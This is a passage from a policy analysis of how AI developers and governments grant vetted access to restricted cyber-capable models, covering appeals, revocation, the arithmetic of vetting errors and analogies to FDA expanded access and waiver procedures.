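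The fourth route is invented, because no existing programme has everything a governed route needs. On the first day, the utility reads that any public water supplier qualifies if it meets four conditions: it names a responsible officer, uses hardware keys, has written consent from its software supplier, and tests only a copy of the control system that is not connected to real pumps. A named panel must decide within ten working days. On day eight the panel refuses, because the software supplier's letter covers an older version of the software. The utility gets a new letter, and by day thirteen it has been granted access for six months.

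If the staff thought the first letter was good enough, they could take the case to a reviewer who had no part in the refusal and who would also have to answer within ten days. The same reviewer would take over if the panel missed its deadline. The utility could still lose, for example if the rules required a security team of ten, but it would learn on the first day that it did not qualify and could spend its time looking for a contractor.

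### Features with evidence behind them

The evidence is best on revocation, because the cases include both revocable and irrevocable access. Meta could not recall LLaMA after the leak, and UK Biobank could not confirm that every old copy of its data was gone. But OpenAI could remove the accounts affected by the fault in its identity checks, and in June Anthropic switched off two models for every user within hours.

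The June shutdown also shows the drawback of revocable access. A developer can cut off a hospital in the same way it cuts off an impostor, and a government can order it to do so. Revocation reduces the harm from admitting the wrong party, but it also makes access less stable unless someone limits the grounds for revocation. OpenAI's rules on hardware keys come closest to such a limit, since users know which change will end their approval and how to regain it.

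Anthropic's own programmes offer the best comparison of access with and without published eligibility rules and a way to apply. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent months negotiating its own terms, whereas government teams can now apply for Defense Access, which has a two-day review target. The application process doesn't explain the whole difference, because the export order also delayed ENISA's access and Anthropic had better safeguards by October. But demand for Red Team Access pushed reviews past their two-week target, which suggests that invitations had missed many organisations that wanted to take part.

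Published criteria also help applicants prepare, as Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence does for small testing firms. But these criteria do little to keep anyone out. Meta said who could apply for LLaMA and still received more than 100,000 requests, far more than it could have examined closely. It is also not known whether clear criteria lead to better choices, since neither OpenAI's announcements nor Anthropic's guide includes the number of applicants refused.

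Time limits have weaker support, partly because the published ones keep changing. In July, Anthropic aimed to answer applicants within two business days. It raised the target to seven business days when it added the Mythos models in October, and has since changed it to two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. In its current guide, Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need to contact the company if their review runs late. The targets are useful estimates, but Anthropic faces no penalty for missing them.

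Vulnerability disclosure is better evidence for deadlines that have a consequence. The 2010 study of CERT/CC's records found that software makers repaired flaws faster once the flaws were public. Because the study measured the effect of publication, an access scheme would need a substitute for it. The scheme could pass late cases to another reviewer, as the invented water route does.

Conditions on use work better when software enforces them than when the applicant only promises to follow them. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its number of permitted users automatically loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit, so enforcement does not depend on anyone noticing the breach. But the same programme accepts an applicant's word that it has carried out background checks on its staff. UK Biobank had a signed promise not to take volunteers' records,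 but its platform let people download them, and the promise did not prevent this.

Some evidence also supports monitoring. OpenAI and Microsoft found state-backed hackers by watching how people used hosted models. UK Biobank kept logs but started reviewing them only after the leak. Logs therefore add little protection unless someone is assigned to review them.

### Features supported mainly by argument

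The cases give only weak support to the main argument for naming the decision-maker, which is that an applicant who does not know who decides cannot put its case to the right person. Everyone knew that Howard Lutnick had signed the June order, so a customer knew whom to sue and a congressman knew where to write, but his name on the letter did not make the order predictable. In the case of the White House list, the campaign group Protect Democracy had to sue four agencies to get the framework's text.

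Giving reasons should help an honest applicant fix a mistake. In October, Anthropic published five general grounds on which it might turn an organisation down:

- its main business lies outside defensive work
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is
- local laws or conditions create a risk that someone could divert the access or compel the organisation to share it
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers
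- it has applied for a tier with stricter requirements than it can meet

By early December the guide no longer included this list. While it did, the list was more useful to applicants before they applied than afterwards. A European supplier of police software could have guessed that it would face extra caution, but if Anthropic had refused it, the reason could have been almost any of the five items. Nobody has measured how many refused applicants could succeed if they were told the specific reason. The survey of genetic data committees suggests it might be many, since incomplete forms were the most common cause of delay.

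There is even less evidence on appeals. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user of OpenAI's community forum says they belong to Anthropic's programme, which verified them instantly. OpenAI turned them down even though the company that checks identity documents had accepted theirs, and support staff said they could not escalate the case. This is only one person's account, but it illustrates the purpose of an appeal, since one of the two companies may well have made a mistake and an outsider cannot tell which.

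Anthropic may be slightly more open to appeals than its programme guide suggests. On its page about identity checks, it mentions looking up a person's stored documents "to review an appeal", so it has some way to reconsider a failed check. It is unknown how often these appeals succeed or whether a different employee hears them. Neither company has published a procedure for appealing the larger judgement that an organisation is too risky or its work unsuitable.

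Independent oversight has a good record of finding faults in the older systems. Government auditors exposed gaps in how NIH protected genetic data, though their audits do not show that oversight reduced misuse. For AI, the closest example is METR's work inside Anthropic, which led to a stricter reading of the company's risk report. But METR was assessing the company's claims about its research and had no say over which customers Anthropic admitted. The case for having an outside body review access decisions therefore rests on an analogy. The analogy is fairly good, because a company that refuses a competitor's partner has the same conflict of interest as one that grades its own safety.

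The effect of a clear legal basis is also hard to assess, because none of the American cases has had one. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce could in principle have put the models on its public list of controlled items. The category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule, which the department rescinded in May 2025. Thirteen months later, it instead sent a private letter to one company, which Rozenshtein calls "standardless". Rozenshtein also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month for a government power to block dangerous models, along with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A statute could provide both the power and the protections, but any claim that it would have led to a better decision in June is a guess.

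### The arithmetic of vetting

Simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers can test some of the case for appeals. Suppose 20,000 organisations and individuals apply for access, and 20 of them are malicious. Suppose also that vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 19,980 |
| Admitted | 2 | 18,981 |
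| Refused | 18 | 999 |

The check is quite accurate, yet more than 98% of the applicants it refuses are legitimate, simply because there were so few malicious ones to begin with. Now suppose all the refused applicants appeal. The reviewer restores 80% of those wrongly refused and mistakenly admits 5% of the malicious ones:

0.80 × 999 ≈ 799 legitimate applicants

0.05 × 18 = 0.9 malicious applicants

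The appeal gives access to about 799 defenders who were wrongly refused and to about one more malicious user. Having no appeal would be hard to justify on these numbers, even if half the wrongly refused applicants gave up and only 400 appealed.

Reapplying, which Anthropic allows after seven days, works less well than appealing. If the same check made an independent decision each time, a second attempt would admit 949 of the 999 legitimate applicants but also 1.8 of the 18 malicious ones. That is 527 defenders for each malicious user, compared with 888 for the appeal. After five attempts, a malicious applicant would have a 41% chance of getting in. Real attempts are not independent. The developer can remember a suspicious applicant, but an impostor can also learn from each refusal.

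### When one misuse is catastrophic

Counting heads treats a malicious user as no more important than a defender. To weigh them properly, let *b* be the average benefit of admitting one defender and *h* the expected harm from admitting one malicious user. The appeal is worth having if

799*b* > 0.9*h*, or roughly *h* < 888*b*.

Opening the route admits 18,981 defenders and two malicious users, so it is worthwhile as long as *h* is below about 9,490*b*. The appeal stops being worthwhile at about a tenth of that level of harm, because it admits people from a riskier group, the refused applicants. About one in 57 of them is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 of the original applicants.

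Suppose each defender prevents $50,000 of damage on average. The next table shows the net result for three levels of expected harm. The largest, $1 billion, is the amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act, one of the two bills before Congress.

| Expected harm per malicious user | Opening the route | Adding the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | gain of $929 million | gain of $31 million |
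| $100 million | gain of $749 million | loss of $50 million |
| $1 billion | loss of $1,051 million | loss of $860 million |

In the middle row, the developer should accept applications but not run this appeal, which is uncomfortable because the 999 refused defenders have done nothing wrong. In the bottom row, even the original vetting is too weak, so the developer should either limit access to a very small group or improve its checks.

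A developer can also limit what a successful appeal grants, for example by admitting the applicant only to a product like Anthropic's scanner, which users cannot instruct. Suppose this limited access keeps half the benefit and cuts the expected harm from $100 million to $5 million. The appeal then gains about $20 million and costs $4.5 million. The refused utility would get its software scanned, if it or its supplier had the source code, and a criminal admitted by mistake would get a list of flaws but no attack code.

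Some of these figures would be hard to estimate. The harm *h* should include only what a person could do beyond what they could already do with a model on sale. In July, The Next Web reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. If attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, *h* falls, and appeals look better again. The benefit *b* also falls, since defenders can use that model too. *h* is probably much higher for GPT-6 Cyber than for the general models.

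The 5% error rate in the appeal is probably too low for the worst applicants. A state intelligence agency with a well-built front company is more likely than an ordinary criminal to fool both the first check and the reviewer, and it could do far more damage. An average error rate doesn't reflect these differences, so a developer would be wise to set the appeal's standard by the most capable impostor it expects rather than the typical one.

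### Limits of the comparison

Eleven cases are too few for statistics, and most of the AI cases happened in 2026 and involved American companies. The cases also can't be treated as separate trials of different rules, because they affected one another. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, and three rows of the table concern Anthropic alone.

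The schemes also differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of any difference in their results. Glasswing began with a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell, while most Daybreak applicants could already use the underlying models. If Daybreak turned out to have fewer cases of misuse, the cause might be its identity checks, its monitoring, or the fact that it mostly offered less dangerous access. The most useful data for a comparison would be how many suitable applicants each scheme refused and how many approved users did harm, but neither is in the public record.

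Developers could easily collect better evidence. Anthropic has more Red Team applications than it can review on time, so it could review those that pass a basic check in random order. Comparing organisations that got access early with those that got it late would show how much the model helps them repair their software. OpenAI could send a random sample of refused Blue applications to a second reviewer who did not know the first result. The rate at which the second reviewer disagreed would give the company its first estimate of the wrongful refusal rate, to replace the 5% assumed in the arithmetic above.

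## When an improvised arrangement is the better choice

When a model first shows a new ability, there may be no criteria yet for who should get access, and the developer must then either decide a few cases by judgement or keep everyone out while it writes a procedure. Legal scholars have long studied a similar choice between detailed rules and case-by-case decisions, and their analysis helps estimate when a rule becomes worth writing.

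### The case for discretion

Discretion is most useful when the decision-maker does not yet know what to ask for. If Anthropic had written admission rules for Glasswing before any partner had tried Mythos Preview, it would probably have looked for organisations that were good at finding flaws. By late May, people who could repair flaws were scarcer than people who could find them. The early rules would have selected for the wrong skill, whereas staff who chose partners one at a time could change their criteria as results came in.

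Writing a procedure also takes time that defenders may not have, which was Anthropic's best reason for choosing Glasswing's first partners without one. An attack already under way leaves even less time. For example, a hospital that finds an intruder in its network cannot wait days for a panel to meet.

Applicants can game published criteria. For example, Anthropic accepts a year-old business registration as part of a small testing firm's evidence, so a foreign intelligence service could register a company now and spend the year collecting the rest. The service would have more trouble preparing for an experienced reviewer who may ask about anything. But a developer can publish its criteria and still keep the right to ask further questions, so the risk of gaming justifies some discretion in each case rather than the absence of criteria.

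A new model can also make existing rules outdated. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific requirements for frontier AI can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. It recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep models safe and secure, and closely oversee how developers apply them. Regulation would probably become more rule-based over time.

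Schuett and colleagues advise governments on what to require of developers, and their advice fits applicants for access less well. It assumes, among other things, that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. OpenAI can pay lawyers to work out what a vague principle requires, but a water utility with six technical staff will struggle to do the same with a vague admission test. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable where their assumptions don't hold.

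### When a rule pays for itself

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards largely by the effort and expense they involve. A speed limit is a rule, because legislators settle the number before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules typically take more effort and expense to create, while standards tend to take more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. A rule is therefore the better choice when similar cases keep coming up, because someone does the hard thinking once instead of every time.

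Suppose a developer needs 1,000 staff-hours to write an access rule and 5 hours to apply it to each applicant. Without a rule, each applicant takes 40 hours. For *n* applicants, the rule is cheaper when

1,000 + 5*n* < 40*n*, or *n* > 28.6,

which means from the 29th applicant on.

| Applicants | Hours with a rule | Hours case by case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,050 | 400 |
| 28 | 1,140 | 1,120 |
| 29 | 1,145 | 1,160 |
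| 50 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Glasswing started with about 50 partners, so on these invented figures a rule would have saved staff time even in the first round, but it would have delayed the first admissions. Five people working a total of 200 hours a week would have needed five weeks to write the rule, and they could have decided 25 cases by judgement in that time. After that, they could have decided 40 cases a week instead of 5 and caught up before the end of the sixth week. The defenders in the greatest hurry would still have lost up to five weeks. The developer could avoid much of that delay by having some staff decide urgent cases while the others write the rule.

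The same calculation gives reason to worry less about rules going out of date. If the developer had to write a new rule from scratch for every model, it would need 29 applicants per model to justify a rule. If revising the old rule took only 200 hours, six applicants would be enough. The second figure is probably more realistic, because most checks on an applicant's identity and security do not depend on the model.

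The total time includes applicants' hours as well as staff hours. If knowing the rule in advance saves each applicant 20 hours, the rule becomes worthwhile at the 19th applicant.

Mistakes about whom to admit could matter far more than the hours spent deciding. A badly chosen rule repeats the same mistake, so a requirement for ten security staff would shut out every small utility. Case-by-case errors are more scattered and harder to notice. Where one wrongly admitted user could do a billion dollars of damage, saving 35 hours per applicant is trivial, and the developer should use whichever method makes fewer serious mistakes. The calculation of hours saved also leaves out fairness, although different reviewers may give two similar hospitals different answers.

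Kaplow's analysis supports improvised access less than it may seem to, because drivers can read even a vague standard before they set out. In April, an organisation outside Glasswing had no admission test to read. Anthropic could have published a sentence saying that it wanted organisations able to repair widely used software. That would have taken about an hour and left its staff nearly as free to choose whom to admit.

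### Connections, pressure and permanence

Some of the best evidence on favouritism comes from trade. In 2018 the US government began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined 7,015 requests, of which officials approved about 15%. They compared the decisions with each firm's political spending around the 2016 election, relative to the firm's size. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much firms differ) in donations to Republicans, who held the presidency, raised the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points.

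Firms do not donate at random, so something else could explain part of this pattern, although it held when the researchers left out particular states and industries. The deciding office had published criteria, and requests that met them did better, but the office lacked effective outside oversight. Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and approval in a separate programme for steel and aluminium tariffs, which the Commerce Department ran and an inspector general oversaw. The two programmes may have differed in other relevant ways, but the comparison suggests that someone needs to check how officials apply published criteria.

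There is no public evidence that donations have affected access to restricted AI models, but existing relationships may matter in other ways. CNBC's July report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major business customers among those given access. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that officials largely left out open-source developers when they previewed their framework for reviewing models.

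Discretion also makes it easier to put pressure on whoever decides. If a minister favours a company that does not meet a developer's published rules, the developer can point to those rules, but without them it has to refuse on its own judgement. Published rules help against informal pressure, though not against a legal order like the one in June.

The pressure can also come from the public. In 2001 Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old American with terminal cancer, campaigned for access to an experimental drug and died that June. *Going “social” to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment* credits the resulting pressure with rapid growth in drug companies' programmes for patients outside trials. Those programmes were probably an improvement, but if companies respond mainly to publicity, patients who can't run a campaign lose out.

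Temporary arrangements can become permanent because the people who run them have little reason to replace them with rules, which take work to write and reduce their power. The White House framework was still unpublished in the autumn, so outsiders could not tell how much of the stopgap that OpenAI had accepted for GPT-5.6 was still in place. But companies have also ended such arrangements without being obliged to. OpenAI ended its GPT-2 partnerships after nine months by releasing the model, and Anthropic replaced Glasswing with published tiers after six months.

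### Putting limits on an exception

A developer can set procedures for granting exceptions even if it cannot foresee each case. The closest official advice is about waivers, which agencies use to excuse someone from a rule. It comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (ACUS, 2017) recommends that agencies treat similar parties alike and announce how long each waiver lasts. It also recommends that they explain their decisions in writing, publish the explanations where possible, and consider revising a regulation if they have granted many similar waivers from it.

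For access to AI models, a somewhat stricter version would have five requirements:

- The decision-maker writes down why the ordinary route would not work and what risk the exception carries.
- Access ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it. ACUS would accept an indefinite waiver if the agency announced it, but with a dangerous model it is safer if forgetting about the account closes it.
- One named person is responsible for the decision.
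- The developer publishes the decision later, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
- After a set number of similar exceptions, the developer must write a rule.

Suppose the hospital with the Friday-night intruder phones a developer. The duty officer calls back on the hospital's public number to confirm who is asking, then opens a monitored seven-day account for use only on the hospital's own network. By Wednesday the officer has written a page explaining the decision, and a colleague who took no part in it has read the explanation and has the authority to close the account. The account closes automatically the next Friday. Three months later the developer publishes the case without naming the hospital.

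If five hospitals called in one month, the developer could expect about 60 such cases a year, twice the number needed in the earlier example for a rule to save as much time as it takes to write. The developer should start writing the rule then rather than wait for the 29th call, because the rule saves time only on future cases. The five files would already contain much of the information needed to write it.

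### How the FDA handles emergencies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had such a procedure, called *expanded access*, since the late 1980s. It lets a patient use an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening condition and no satisfactory alternative, the possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the drug's development.

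Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Expanded Access* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting with FDA staff, describes a process that begins when the patient's doctor asks the company that makes the drug to provide it. If the company agrees, the doctor applies to the FDA. An ethics board also reviews the treatment to protect the patient's rights. In an emergency, the doctor can treat the patient first and complete most of the paperwork later. The table covers new applications for a single patient. It combines the rules in FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026) with response times from a 2017 review by the audit office GAO and approvals from FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*.

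| | Emergency | Not an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| **First request** | By phone or other quick means | In writing |
| **Treatment may begin** | As soon as the FDA agrees | After 30 days, or sooner if the FDA agrees |
| **Ethics board** | Told within 5 working days | Must agree beforehand |
| **Written application** | Within 15 working days | Before treatment |
| **Median response, 2012–2015** | Less than a day | 3 days for drugs, 19 for biological products |
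| **Allowed, financial year 2023** | 770 of 770 | 1,491 of 1,518 |

The FDA reserves the emergency route for patients who need treatment within hours or before the next working day. If it decides a case is not an emergency, the doctor has to use the slower route. The agency normally authorises a single course of treatment for a stated period. If it expects several similar emergencies, it may ask the company to set up a programme for a group of patients, which replaces repeated exceptions with a standing arrangement.

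The procedure has also coped with a sudden rise in demand. Emergency requests for biological products rose from 141 in the 2019 financial year to 6,292 in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic began, and the FDA allowed all but seven. But approval is not automatic. The FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive* records that in 2018 the agency received many requests for one product and found the risks unreasonable or the information insufficient.

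These approval rates leave out patients whom the companies refused. The FDA cannot make a company supply a drug. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the agency has said that companies deny most requests, often because of supply or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Unapproved Drugs* notes that manufacturers do not report how many requests they receive. An AI developer could likewise report a high approval rate at its final stage after turning most applicants away earlier.

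Companies must publish their policies for considering requests, including a contact, general criteria and the expected time to acknowledge a request. In a later review, GAO checked 29 manufacturers' websites and found policies on 23. Four of those policies ruled out individual requests, so doctors at least know not to ask those companies.

The drug company Janssen went further and asked an outside committee at New York University to review requests with the patients' names removed. The committee included doctors, ethicists and patient representatives and met weekly. In the second half of 2015 it recommended approving 60 of 76 requests, and Janssen approved all 60. Similarly, an AI developer's own staff could check who an applicant is while an outside committee judges the need without seeing the name. This would reduce the advantage of well-connected companies, though the committee might recognise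 a large applicant from the description of its network.

The FDA can approve requests so often partly because a mistake mainly harms a patient who is already gravely ill and has consented to the risk. A wrongly admitted AI user could harm strangers who have not consented. The FDA's default of letting treatment go ahead if the agency does not object within 30 days would also be dangerous for a restricted model.

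A developer can close an account within minutes and read the record of what the user did, so approval by phone is reasonable for a few days of monitored access to a hosted model. It would be reckless for a copy of the weights, which the developer cannot take back.
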